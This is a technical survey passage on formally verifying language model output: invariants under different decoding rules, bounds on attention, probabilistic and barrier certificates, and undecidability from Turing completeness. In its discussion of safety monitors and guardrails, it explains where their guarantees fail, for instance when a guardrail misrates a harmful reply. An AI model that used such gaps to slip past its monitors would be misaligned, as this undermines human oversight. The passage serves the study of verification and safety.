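Invariants can be proved even though the state grows with each token. For example, the prefix always begins with the prompt. Invariants that depend on the model are scarce, however. *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models* (Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco, 2026) presents the generation loop as a short program and states the invariant that the prefix so far has probability above zero. This holds for every language model, because the decoder only picks tokens with positive probability, and it gives no information about the text.

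Few invariants have been proved mainly because the inductive step is hard to check on a network of realistic size. Two other explanations are partly right. Sampling may make every text possible, which leaves no interesting invariant to prove, and most of what people want from a text may have no formal definition.

### When every text is possible

As in the phone number example, plain sampling in exact arithmetic can produce every continuation of the prompt up to the length limit, because the softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. An invariant must be true of every reachable prefix, and so of every such continuation. Whether a statement about the text is an invariant therefore depends on the prompt and the vocabulary but not on the model's weights, so a trained model and a model with random weights have the same invariants.

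This argument applies only to plain sampling. Iturbide and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompt "An example of real number in the interval [0, 1) is:" and allowed only tokens that fit the pattern "0." followed by digits. Sampling from all the permitted tokens could produce any such decimal. When they also limited the choice to the model's 200 most probable tokens at each step, the only answers it could finish were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. It finished one of these with probability 0.566 and otherwise got stuck with no permitted token. Greedy decoding left only 0.5. The claim that every finished answer is below 0.6 is therefore false under plain sampling from the permitted tokens but true with the top-200 cut, and it is a fact about GPT-2 rather than about loops in general.

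Newer models give similar results. Iturbide and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for a number between −1 and 1, with its default settings (top-k with k = 20, top-p with p = 0.8, temperature 0.7). They explored the possible replies up to a length of four and found that the model could not write a negative number.

The decoding rule determines what a proof has to show:

- **Top-k.** To show that a token never comes next, we must show that at least k other tokens outscore it on every prefix the invariant allows.
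- **Top-p.** The tokens that outscore it must have probabilities that already add up to p. When the model is unsure, the decoder keeps many tokens. If 50,000 tokens were equally likely, p = 0.9 would keep 45,000 of them.
- **Greedy.** Some other token must outscore it on every prefix the invariant allows.

The phone number example shows how an invariant might be strengthened under top-k sampling. "The prefix does not contain the number" fails consecution if the model has written all but the last token of the number and the last token is in the top k, which is likely if the model has memorised the number. A better candidate is "the prefix does not contain the first three tokens of the number", which satisfies consecution if the third token is outside the top k whenever the first two have just appeared. The proof would have to cover every way of splitting the number into tokens.

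Greedy decoding from a single prompt follows only one path. If the run ends, we can check any claim about the text by running it once, without induction. Induction becomes useful when a claim covers many prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens, and each has its own path.

Rounding can also remove tokens from the support. In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability below about 10⁻⁴⁵ becomes zero, which happens when a token's score is about 104 below the highest. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.1 reduces that gap to about 10.4. A claim that a model never produces a certain output can then be true even under plain sampling, but it depends on the number format and on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, so the proof might not hold on different hardware.

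### Checking one step on every prefix

For ordinary programs, finding an invariant is usually harder than checking it. For a transformer, checking is hard too, because proving consecution requires reasoning about what the network computes on every prefix the invariant allows.

A transformer has a separate vector for every token in the prefix, so a verifier normally analyses a different computation for each prefix length, whereas one snapshot network was enough for a recurrent network. The computation also grows quickly with length. In a model with 512 numbers per vector, just comparing queries with keys takes 204,800 multiplications per layer for 20 tokens and 512 million for 1,000 tokens.

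These products create a difficulty that feed-forward networks do not have, because both factors depend on the input. Suppose a query entry x and a key entry y both lie between 0 and 1. Fast verifiers replace the surface xy with a plane above it. The planes x and y are both valid, since xy is at most x and at most y. But at x = 0.9 and y = 0.1, where the product is 0.09, the plane y gives a much tighter bound (0.1) than the plane x (0.9). An established method always uses the same plane. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, instead blend the two planes and search, for each product, for the blend that makes the proof succeed.

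Liu and colleagues tested this on ten models that classify the sentiment of a sentence. The models had one to six layers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer model. In each of 1,400 tasks, they shifted the vector of a single word and measured how large the shift could be before the tool failed to prove that the classification stayed the same. On six-layer models, the new method could prove this for shifts up to 3.6 times as large as the established method could. Liu and colleagues still describe transformer verification as being at "a very early stage".

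The softmax inside attention, which turns scores into weights, is another source of error. Verifiers often have only a separate range for each score. In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) compute the exact worst case given those ranges. They prove that it occurs when each score is at the top or bottom of its range, and that after sorting, a head reading K tokens has only K + 1 combinations to check. They also prove that no method using only these ranges can do better.

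This best possible bound still certifies few cases on longer inputs. In 600 trials at each length on synthetic attention, it certified 18% of cases with 4 tokens, 5.3% with 8, 0.7% with 16, and none with 32, 64 or 128. Part of the decline reflected a real loss of robustness, because the strongest attacks that Rezazadeh and Davoodi found also came closer to changing the answer as the length grew. Length is not the only factor, since on small models that tell handwritten zeros from ones, their verifier certified 77.8% of images cut into 16 patches and 92.5% of images cut into 49, for the same change in the pixels.

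The most recent result is for a language model, but it covers only one attention head at a time. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that finding a head's worst case is NP-hard, even with two tokens, when the query and keys can both vary and each vector can be anywhere in a box. The problem can be solved efficiently if the query is fixed, but an inductive step cannot fix the query because the latest token differs from prefix to prefix.

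Ataei's certificates covered all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on prompts of 19 to 22 tokens. When every vector could move by up to 1% of its length, the certificate for a head reading five tokens overshot the worst observed case by about a tenth of the output's actual range. CROWN, a standard fast method, overshot by more than twice the range. Ataei's certificates took a median of 22 seconds each on a workstation, compared with at most 0.02 seconds for CROWN.

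Certifying heads separately does not certify a network, because bounds get looser as operations are combined. Suppose x² + y² is at most 1. Bounding each square separately gives a limit of 1 + 1 = 2, even though x² and y² cannot both be 1. Similarly, bounding coordinates separately makes the bound on one quantity inside GPT-2 small's normalisation step 767 times too large. For the curved part of what a whole GPT-2 block computes, Ataei's theory predicts a median overestimate of about 140 times, and CROWN's measured bounds were even looser. Ataei leaves certification through several layers to future work.

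The last row of this table shows what an inductive step would require:

| | Network | Input length | What may vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Sentiment classifiers of up to 6 layers | One sentence | One word's vector |
| Rezazadeh and Davoodi | Small image classifiers | 16 or 49 patches | Every pixel, by 0.02 to 0.05 |
| Ataei | One head of GPT-2 small | 5 to 13 tokens | Every vector, by up to 2% of its length |
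| An inductive step | The whole language model | Every length up to the window | Every token, to any other the invariant allows |

The difference in the last column may matter even more than the difference in size. Robustness tools study small shifts around one known input, but replacing one word with another usually moves its vector a long way. Ataei shows that the exact worst case for a single head is efficiently computable if each position can hold only vectors from a given list. This suits the first layer, where a position's vector depends only on its token and its place in the text, so the possible vectors can be listed from the vocabulary. In later layers, each vector also depends on the tokens before it, so the list grows with the number of possible prefixes.

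A verifier can bound a transformer for all lengths at once. An attention head outputs a weighted average, so if every value it reads is between −1 and 3, the output is between −1 and 3 whether there are ten tokens or ten thousand. A verifier could carry such intervals through every layer, but they are very wide. Even when Ataei's experiments moved each vector by at most 2%, interval bounds on a single head overshot by 5.7 to 19 times the output's real range. If every token could vary freely, the intervals would almost certainly be too wide to show that one token outscores another. Better bounds also can't remove the obstacle of undecidability when length is unlimited.

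### Requirements without a definition

Even a perfect verifier needs a precise statement to verify. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that bounds the probability that a reply obeys a rule, but the tool requires a yes-or-no test for every prefix. A text search can test whether a reply contains an email address from a certain list, but there is no comparable test for whether a reply is cruel.

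The usual substitute is another model's judgment. *C-SafeGen* (2026) defines the risk of a reply as one minus the probability of "safe" according to a guardrail model, and looks for generation settings that keep this risk below a threshold. This definition is precise, but any guarantee based on it concerns the guardrail's score, so a harmful reply that the guardrail rates as safe counts as safe. To prove an invariant, the verifier would also have to handle two networks instead of one.

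A further problem with judging prefixes is that an unacceptable prefix can become part of an acceptable reply. For example, "Put butter on a burn" is bad advice by itself, but a model might continue with ", people used to say, but doctors advise against it". By Alpern and Schneider's definition, a requirement is not a safety property if later text can repair a violation. A monitor that tests every prefix for such a requirement will reject some acceptable replies.

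Invariants are scarce even for requirements that have definitions. A program can check whether brackets match or whether a number is in a given range. Suresh and colleagues also handle arithmetic expressions, whose correctness is clear only once they are complete. Their test accepts every prefix that could still lead to a correct expression, then checks the whole expression when a marker shows that it has ended. For rules of syntax, a mask can enforce the invariant by changing which tokens have nonzero probability.

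### Allowing a small probability of failure

Since the claim that a violation never occurs is false under plain sampling, a natural alternative is to claim that one occurs with probability at most p. But even a small risk at each step adds up over a long output. Suppose that at every step the chance of a violation, given none so far, is one in a million. The probability of at least one violation in n steps is then 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, which is about 0.1% after 1,000 steps, 12% after 128,000 and 63% after a million. To keep the total below 1% over a million steps, the risk at each step can be at most about one in a hundred million.

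If the loop never stops and the risk of a violation at each step stays at one in a million, a violation is eventually certain. But if the model also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending its reply at each step, the total risk is 10⁻⁶ / (10⁻⁶ + 10⁻³), or about 0.1%, even with no limit on length.

A *supermartingale* certificate extends this reasoning to risks that vary with the state. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never more than its current value. The certificate is a function B that gives each state a non-negative number and meets three conditions:

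- B is at most p at the start.
- From any state that is not bad, the expected value of B after one step is at most its current value.
- B is at least 1 at every bad state.

The probability of ever reaching a bad state is then at most p. If each run stops at its first bad state, the expected value of B is still at most p after any number of steps. B is at least 1 in runs that have reached a bad state and at least 0 in the others, so the share of runs that have reached one cannot exceed p.

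These conditions match initiation, consecution and safety. If p is 0, "B = 0" is an ordinary inductive invariant, because B is 0 at the start and an expected value of 0 means that B is 0 for every possible successor.

For example, suppose a toy model writes only brackets. It starts with one bracket open, opens another with probability 1/3, closes one with probability 2/3, and stops when none are open. The bad state is having ten open at once. Let B = 2ᶜ / 1,024, where c is the number of open brackets. Since (1/3) × 2ᶜ⁺¹ + (2/3) × 2ᶜ⁻¹ = 2ᶜ, the expected value of B does not change. B starts at 2/1,024 and equals 1 when ten brackets are open, so the probability of ever having ten open is at most about 0.2%, for runs of any length. The exact probability is about 0.1%.

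If the claim is true, the probability of eventually reaching a bad state from the current prefix is, in principle, always a suitable B. For this B, "B = 0" means that the run can no longer reach a bad state. But computing this probability for a language model would mean following every possible continuation. Checking a simpler candidate requires bounds on an average over the whole vocabulary at every prefix, so the verifier needs to know each token's probability, not only which tokens are possible. Moving to probabilities makes more claims true, but it makes the inductive step harder to check.

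### Barrier functions learned from data

Control engineers use a related tool, the *barrier certificate*, for systems such as robots. *BarrierBench* (2025) describes barrier certificates as functions that characterise inductive invariants and provably separate safe regions from unsafe ones. In one common form, a function b is positive on safe states and can lose at most a fixed fraction of its value at each step. If b starts at 1 and loses at most 10% per step, it can fall to 0.9 and then 0.81 but never reaches zero. A *control barrier function* adds a controller, which changes the system's motion as little as possible whenever the condition would otherwise fail.

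For text, researchers have trained neural networks to serve as such functions. Training replaces the search for a formula, but the result is only a candidate. A proof requires the step condition to hold at every state the system can reach, and training data covers only a sample of those states.

In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) train barrier functions on a language model's hidden vectors, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. They use replies labeled safe or unsafe, and every token position in an unsafe reply gets the unsafe label, including harmless opening words. During generation, if a barrier function marks the current vector as unsafe, the software applies the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition and continues from the corrected vector.

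In experiments across four model families and ten kinds of attack, Tran and colleagues found far fewer successful attacks, but their guarantee holds only if the learned barrier captures the intended property. It also applies only to a simplified system in which the controller sets how the hidden vector changes. In the real model, the vector at one layer is not a complete state, because the next vector also depends on the cache. The layers above still determine the token, so a vector on the safe side of the barrier does not guarantee safe text.

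*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proves more about a more idealised system. Its controller is meant to keep a classifier's toxicity score at least a set distance below a threshold. The paper proves that if the distance starts above this target, it never falls below the target, and if it starts lower, it never falls below its starting value.

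In Singh and colleagues' model, time represents depth, so the proof follows vectors through the layers of the network rather than through a sequence of generated tokens. The proof also assumes a smooth classifier, continuous layers and a controller that can change the first token's vector by any amount. They state that they do not model sampling or finite precision, and that the guarantees do not describe deployed models. Their experiments are simulations on a small transformer.

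In *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) add a safety budget to the state of token-by-token generation, and a separate cost model determines how much of it each token uses. The invariant is that the budget has not run out. They prove that if the penalty for exhausting the budget is large enough, an optimal decoding policy stays within it with probability one. The guarantee depends on the cost model and on actually finding that policy.

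Their software, InferenceGuard, approximates the policy with a trained network and a search over several candidate continuations, so the theorem does not cover its output. The measured share of safe replies was 94.46% for Alpaca-7B, 98.45% for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, 98.97% for Vicuna-7B and 100% for Beaver-7B-v3. Even the 100% result comes from a finite test, so it does not prove that a reply will be safe with probability one.

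For conversations, a step can be a whole turn instead of a token. *TRACE* (2026) describes NBF-LLM, a system by Hu and colleagues that learns a barrier function over a numerical summary of the dialogue and blocks turns that it predicts would make the conversation unsafe. NBF-LLM was trained on data from four methods of attacking GPT-3.5-turbo over several turns, but *TRACE* tests it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. No proof about GPT-3.5-turbo would carry over to Llama, because a barrier certificate is valid only for a particular transition rule and the two models have different ones.

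## Turing completeness and what it makes undecidable

Better verifiers would make the inductive step easier to check, but no verifier can settle every question about text of unlimited length. Under certain assumptions, a transformer that rereads its own output can compute anything a computer can. Predicting its text is then as hard as predicting what an arbitrary program will do, and some questions about programs can't be answered by any general method.

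### Turing machines and the halting problem

A *Turing machine*, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936, is a minimal model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells that each hold one symbol, a head positioned over one cell, and a fixed, finite table of rules. At each step, the machine reads the symbol under the head. Based on that symbol and the machine's current state, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move the head and the next state. The machine stops if it enters a halting state. The tape has no end, so the machine never runs out of memory. A system is *Turing-complete* if it can compute everything that Turing machines can.

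The *halting problem* is to determine whether a given program will stop on a given input. Turing proved that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no procedure answers it correctly in every case. Suppose a program H could. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. If it does, D loops forever, and if it doesn't, D stops. When given its own text, D would therefore stop if and only if it doesn't stop. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

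Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to nearly every question about a program's results. If some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property depends only on which output a program gives for each input, then no procedure can determine for every program whether it has the property. "It never outputs this phone number" is such a property, but "it has fewer than 100 lines" is not, because it concerns the program's text.

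### How a chain of thought runs a machine

A transformer has no tape, but its chain of thought can record what the machine did at each step, and any cell's contents can be worked out from that record. Here is a machine with two states, A and B, that starts in state A on a tape of 0s:

| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 0, move right, go to B |
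| B | write 1, move left, go to A | halt |

The model writes one token per step, containing the symbol written, the move and the next state:

| Step | State | Head at cell | Symbol read | Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0 | 1, right, B |
| 2 | B | 1 | 0 | 1, left, A |
| 3 | A | 0 | 1 | 0, right, B |
| 4 | B | 1 | 1 | halt |

At step 3, the model gets the state, A, from the previous token. The head's position is the number of moves right minus the number of moves left, which is 0. To find the symbol in cell 0, the model looks for the latest token it wrote when the head was there. This is token 1, which wrote a 1. If there were no such token, the cell would still hold its original 0. The network then needs only the rule for state A and symbol 1. Nine different tokens are enough for this machine, however long it runs.

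Suppose we replace "halt" with "write 1, move left, go to A". At step 5 the head is back at cell 0, which the machine has written to twice, so the model has to use token 3 rather than token 1. The machine repeats the same four steps forever, so the halt token never appears.

Attention can search for tokens that belong to a given tape cell, and Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain one way in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*. Attention computes averages rather than sums, so at the i-th token it can produce s/i, where s is the head's position, and 1/i. Scaling this pair to length 1 cancels the i and leaves (s, 1)/√(s² + 1), which depends only on the cell. The dot product of two tokens' vectors is 1 if they belong to the same cell and smaller otherwise, such as 0.71 for cells 0 and 1. Qiu and colleagues add a small term that breaks ties in favour of the earliest match, and reversing its sign favours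 the latest.

The products get closer together as the cell numbers grow. For cells 100 and 101 the product is about 0.999999995, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 1, so the model could not tell the two cells apart. The construction therefore needs more precision for longer runs.

### The theorems and their assumptions

Most of the proofs use *hard attention*, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring position, or splits it equally among positions tied for the highest score. Softmax attention gives every position some weight. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that only softmax is in wide use.

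In 2019, Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic published the proof that much later work builds on, and a journal version, *Attention is Turing-Complete*, followed in 2021. The transformer in their proof writes one output per machine step, as in the trace above, according to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brosamle and Eckstein, 2026). It has an older design in which one network reads the input and another writes the output. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) adapts the technique to the single-network design of current language models, with some changes to the masking and normalisation.

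Both constructions need a context window that holds the entire input and chain of thought. According to Qiu and colleagues, the number of bits of precision the 2021 construction needs is proportional to log(n + t), for an input of n symbols and a run of t steps. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, classify the 2019 construction as assuming exact arithmetic.

These proofs build a different transformer for each machine. Qiu and colleagues instead prove that one fixed transformer is enough if the prompt contains the program. Their programs control two tapes with instructions that move a head, write a 0 or 1, jump to another instruction depending on a cell, or halt. The model's vocabulary has only 23 tokens. A program's prompt is the same for every input, and the model needs on the order of t log t tokens to reproduce t steps of an ordinary Turing machine. The proof assumes hard attention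 and exact arithmetic, though precision proportional to log(n + t) bits is also enough.

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, keep both the precision and the number of parameters fixed. Their transformer uses its context window as a queue, with one token for each tape cell the Turing machine needs. Each token holds one symbol and a state. To write the next token, a single attention head copies the symbol from the oldest token in the window, and the newest token supplies the state. The oldest token then drops out, so the tape's contents circulate through the window.

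The window therefore has to grow only with the machine's memory, not with its running time. If a machine takes a million steps but uses 1,000 cells, the window needs on the order of 1,000 tokens. But the chain of thought can reach on the order of a billion tokens, because the model may have to write out the whole tape for every step.

Softmax makes it harder to single out one token in a long text. If the right token's score is 10 above all the others, it gets 96% of the weight among 1,000 tokens but only 2% among a million. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) multiply the scores by log n, where n is the text's length, which keeps the weight concentrated as the text grows. They also simulate a *counter machine*, which stores whole numbers that it can increase, decrease and compare with zero, so they don't need to search for a tape cell. Such machines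 are also Turing-complete, and attention can recover a counter's value by counting the tokens that changed it.

Jiang and colleagues prove that their basic model is Turing-complete for inputs made of one repeated letter, but cannot recognise palindromes because it relies on counting, which ignores order. It becomes Turing-complete for all inputs if attention also uses the distance between tokens. They also prove that an idealised training procedure, given all inputs up to some length, finds a model that works at every length.

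Brosamle and Eckstein allow the network itself to grow. According to Qiao and colleagues, its depth grows with log t and its precision only with log log t.

| | Attention | What grows with the input or the run |
|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues (2021) | Hard | Window and precision |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Hard | Window and precision |
| Qiu and colleagues | Hard | Window and precision |
| Li and Wang | Hard | Window and positional encoding |
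| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax | Window, precision and the factor log n |
| Brosamle and Eckstein | Softmax | Depth, width and precision |

### From halting to a safety property

In the construction by Qiu and colleagues, the model writes the token # in its chain of thought exactly when the program halts. The claim "the model never writes #" is a safety property.

No verifier can take any prompt for this model and always determine correctly whether the claim "the model never writes #" holds. Such a verifier would solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do. Given a program and an input, we could write them as a prompt, and the model would write # exactly when the program halts. We could then use the verifier to determine whether it halts. The same argument applies to the liveness property "the model eventually writes #".

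If the model ever writes #, running it long enough will show this, but only a proof can show that it never does.

The constructions by Pérez and colleagues and by Merrill and Sabharwal use a separate transformer for each Turing machine, so they show only that no verification procedure works for all models. Qiu and colleagues' result is stronger because it shows that no procedure works for all prompts, even when the model is fixed and the verifier's designer knows every weight.

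For one model and one prompt under greedy decoding, whether # ever appears is trivially decidable. The answer is either yes or no, so one of two programs, "print yes" or "print no", is correct. That doesn't tell us which one. For example, a prompt could make the model search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and output # if it finds one. Proving that # never appears would then prove Goldbach's conjecture. Another prompt could make the model search for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics, and output # if it finds one. If those axioms are consistent, # never appears, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the axioms cannot prove this.

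All this assumes greedy decoding or another rule that gives some tokens zero probability. Plain sampling gives every token a positive probability, so the claim that # never appears is false. But questions about probabilities can be undecidable too. *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Nowak, Svete and colleagues, 2024) proves that transformers with logarithmic precision can simulate any probabilistic Turing machine, which picks its steps at random. An ordinary Turing machine is the special case that makes no random choices, so it halts with probability 0 or 1. Therefore no procedure can decide, for every such model, whether it halts with probability above one half.

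### One fixed model with finite precision

In practice, people use a model with a fixed context window and number format on inputs of every length. Cui and colleagues argue that most Turing-completeness proofs instead concern a family of models in which longer inputs get a larger window or more precision. They compare this with electronic circuits. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so theorists study families with one circuit for each length and don't call a single circuit Turing-complete.

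Qiao and colleagues prove that a single transformer with finite precision is not Turing-complete, even if it can read inputs of any length. They show that it cannot correctly compute all the sums 1+1, 1+1+1 and so on, because beyond some length it gives the same answer to two sums that differ by a fixed number of terms.

One reason is the positional encoding, which uses sines and cosines of angles that increase with distance. After rounding, these values repeat exactly after some number of positions, so identical terms that far apart look the same. The other reason is the softmax, which divides by a sum over all the tokens. If the repeated terms are too small to change the rounded sum, adding more of them has no effect. Otherwise, enough of them push the sum past the largest number the format can store. In Qiao and colleagues' arithmetic, dividing by such a number gives zero, so the attention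 head contributes nothing, however many more terms are added.

This theorem concerns extremely long inputs. With q decimal places, the proof relies on more than 10^(2q) matching positions, which is more than 100 trillion for q = 7. A model may fail at arithmetic on much shorter inputs, but the theorem doesn't show this.

Exact arithmetic doesn't fully remove the problem. Qiao and colleagues also prove that changing any one token except the last in an n-token text changes the output scores of a fixed softmax transformer with L layers by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n. This bound goes to zero as n grows, so the model cannot keep a fixed margin between the right token and the runner-up if the answer depends on a single distant digit. For a 12-layer model, however, (ln n)^11/n falls below 1 only beyond about 5 × 10¹⁷ tokens. Jiang and colleagues avoid this limit by multiplying the scores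 by log n, which a fixed transformer can't do.

Another theorem applies to trained models and does not assume a margin. If the trained weights follow a continuous probability distribution, and the model has only a limited number of ways to write its chain of thought for each input, then the probability that it computes arithmetic correctly at every length is zero. In practice, weights have finitely many bits, so their distribution is not continuous. Qiao and colleagues leave open whether a transformer with exact arithmetic is Turing-complete if none of these conditions apply.

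Li and Wang also use fixed precision, yet their transformers are Turing-complete because the positional encoding changes with the window length. Their model has to find the oldest token in a window of length s, so the encoding marks the token exactly s − 1 places back (999 for a window of 1,000 tokens, 1,999 for 2,000). Li and Wang state that only the window and this encoding change for longer inputs. Their "constant size" therefore refers to the weights and allows a new encoding for each length. If we fix the encoding, the model has a tape of s cells and cannot simulate a machine that needs more.

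The results are consistent because Li and Wang's theorem is about a family of transformers that share their weights, whereas Qiao and colleagues' theorem is about a single transformer with fixed weights and a fixed encoding.

Adding memory outside the model restores Turing completeness. Qiao and colleagues define an agent with two fixed-precision transformers, one that selects the next action and one that carries it out, plus a memory and four simple tools. The tools don't depend on the program, and each runs in time proportional to the length of its input. For every Turing machine, some agent computes the same results, taking one round per machine step. The agent's memory has to grow with the length of the run. General questions about such agents are therefore undecidable, even though their transformers have finite precision.

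Qiao and colleagues also tested three language models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators, comparing a single reply with an agent that did one operation at a time. At 30 operators, the agent was more accurate by 18 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. On short expressions it sometimes did worse, because a mistake in any step makes the final answer wrong. Thirty operators fit easily in a context window, so these results concern reliability and neither confirm nor contradict the theorems.

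### Deciding properties when memory is bounded

If a model decodes greedily and its state is its last W tokens, a program can decide whether a given token will ever appear. The program runs the model and counts the steps. Greedy decoding must eventually repeat a window, so if the token hasn't appeared by the time the count exceeds the number of possible windows, it never will. For a window of 8,192 tokens with 16 bits each, the window and the counter need only 16 kilobytes each, on top of the memory the model itself uses. But the running time can be impractical, because the program may need as many steps as there are possible windows.

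Li and Wang's theorem implies that we can't expect a much faster method in general. They prove that transformers of constant size with a window proportional to s can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to s. If s can be any polynomial in the length of the input, these problems form the class PSPACE, which includes some that researchers widely believe have no polynomial-time algorithm, such as solving Sokoban puzzles in general.

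A fast method for determining whether a transformer ever writes a given token would solve all of these problems quickly. We would build the transformer that solves the puzzle, give it the puzzle as a prompt, and use the method to check whether it ever writes "yes". The construction uses only one layer and one attention head, so the difficulty comes from the length of the run, not the size of the network. By Savitch's 1970 theorem, the problem stays in PSPACE even when the decoding rule allows several tokens at each step.

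This applies when the verifier has to handle windows of any length. A single model with a fixed window size has finitely many possible prompts, so complexity theory doesn't rule out the question being easy.

When an input is longer than the context window, the system's computational power also depends on how the software feeds the input to the model. Cui and colleagues analyse this for transformers with a fixed window and fixed precision. If the software replaces a full window with a summary and then reads on, the whole system is equivalent to a finite automaton, so it can't, for example, recognise palindromes of unlimited length. This limited power makes verification easier in principle, because an algorithm can determine whether any prompt of any length leads to a given token. But the automaton can be enormous, because its number of states grows exponentially with the memory needed to run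 the transformer.

The second method keeps the whole text in a queue. At each step, the model reads the first W tokens and generates a new one, and the software removes the first token from the queue and adds the new one to the back. Cui and colleagues prove that this system has the same power as a Turing machine whose memory is proportional to the length of its input, and that a window of two tokens is enough. The system's behavior on any single prompt is decidable because the queue never grows and so has finitely many possible contents.

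It is undecidable whether any prompt makes a given system write *accept*. Given a Turing machine M, we can build a system that accepts a prompt only if it is a complete record of M running from a blank tape until it halts. Checking such a record requires no more memory than the record itself. The system therefore accepts some prompt if and only if M halts.

Cui and colleagues cite earlier work by Schuurmans and others showing that the queue system becomes Turing-complete if the model can add two tokens per step instead of one, because this lets the queue grow. The halting problem then applies even to a single prompt, although the model's window is still only two tokens long.

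### What undecidability rules out

Undecidability rules out a verifier that always finishes, is always correct and works for every prompt of a Turing-complete system. It also limits proofs by invariant, because a program must be able to check the invariant, and it generally cannot check "this state is reachable". Suppose a program can correctly check any proposed proof in some notation for invariants. For each prompt, we could run the model while trying every possible proof in order of length. If every prompt that never leads to # had a proof, either the model would write # or the search would find a proof, which would solve the halting problem. So for any such notation, some prompts never lead to # but have no proof.

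A verifier can be useful even if it sometimes gives no answer, as with the procedure of Hosseini and colleagues for recurrent networks. Similarly, no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is correct, but Turing proved that his factorial program was.

The theorems also show only that certain weights exist, not that a trained model has them. Jiang and colleagues' learning result comes closest to showing this, but it concerns an idealised training procedure. A particular trained model might obey a simple rule on every prompt, and a proof of that rule would not conflict with any of these results. If the model also has a limited window, a fixed number format and no memory outside the window, every claim about which tokens can appear is decidable, and the only obstacle is the amount of computation needed to check it.

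## Would models with a fixed-size state bring invariants back?

Some language models, like older recurrent networks, update a fixed-size memory with each token instead of keeping a growing cache. One query about a single step could therefore, in principle, cover every step of a text of any length. Researchers have already proved invariants for the memory of such models, but these invariants do not yet establish which tokens the model will write.

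### Folding the past into a fixed memory

Several families of models have a fixed-size state. *State-space models*, the best known being Mamba, adapt equations that engineers use for physical systems. *Linear attention* removes the softmax from attention. RWKV is a recurrent design that trains in parallel like a transformer, and xLSTM is a successor to the LSTM.

Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, give the update for one head of Mamba-2, here with the letters changed:

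```
H = a·H + w vᵀ
y = Hᵀ r
```

The memory H is a table with N rows and P columns. For each token, the model computes a list v of P values to store, a vector w that sets how strongly each row receives them, and a gate a, the share of the old memory to keep. The output y is a mixture of the rows in the proportions given by the vector r. The table stays the same size however many tokens the model processes.

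Suppose the memory is a table with two rows and one column, and a gate of 0.9 multiplies the old entries at each step before the new value is added. The first token writes 5 to the top row, the second writes 3 to the bottom row, and the third writes 2 to the top row. The memory goes from (5, 0) to (4.5, 3) to (6.05, 2.7). Reading the top row gives 6.05, which is 0.81 × 5 + 2. The model can't recover the 5 and the 2 from this number, whereas a transformer would still have a separate entry for each token.

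If the gate is always 1, the output is the sum of (w · r)v over all past tokens. This is attention without the softmax, with r as the query, w as the key and v as the value. The softmax makes each token's weight depend on every other token's score, so a transformer has to keep all the keys. Without it, the model can add up the outer products of w and v as the tokens arrive, which is how linear attention avoids a cache.

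### A region that every step preserves

Suppose the memory is a single number h that starts at 0, and each step replaces it by 0.9h + u, where the input u lies between −1 and 1. The statement "h is between −10 and 10" is an inductive invariant, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. It holds after any number of steps, for every sequence of inputs.

The best straight-line bound of the kind Jacoby and colleagues used would be h ≤ t − 1, which allows 999 at step 1,000. A constant bound exists here because the memory loses a tenth of its content at each step. With a gate of 0.99, the smallest constant bound is 100, and with a gate of 1 no constant bound exists, because the inputs can add up without limit.

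In Mamba the gate changes with every token, but the gate and the input change together. Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, write the update of a single memory number as

```
h = a·h + (1 − a)·c
```

where a = exp(−λΔ). The rate λ is fixed after training, and the model computes the timescale Δ and the value c from the input. Since a is always between 0 and 1, the new memory is a weighted average of the old memory and c. If c always lies between −M and M, and h starts there, h can never leave that range, whatever the gates do.

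A verifier loses this if it bounds the gate and the input term separately. Suppose a can be anything from 0.5 to 0.999 and c lies between −10 and 10. The memory then stays between −10 and 10. Separate bounds are 0.5 × 10 = 5 for the input term and 0.999 for the gate, which together give a radius of 5 / 0.001 = 5,000. This overestimate comes from allowing the model to keep nearly everything and write at full strength in the same step, which never happens.

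To find M for a trained model, Humphries and Midgley start from layer normalisation, which opens each block of the network. It shifts and rescales a list of numbers so that their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is at most 1. In a list of 64 numbers, none can then exceed √63, or about 7.9, before the model applies its own fixed scaling. This bound holds for every input, so they don't need to assume that the inputs are small. They carry the resulting intervals through the rest of the block to get a range for c.

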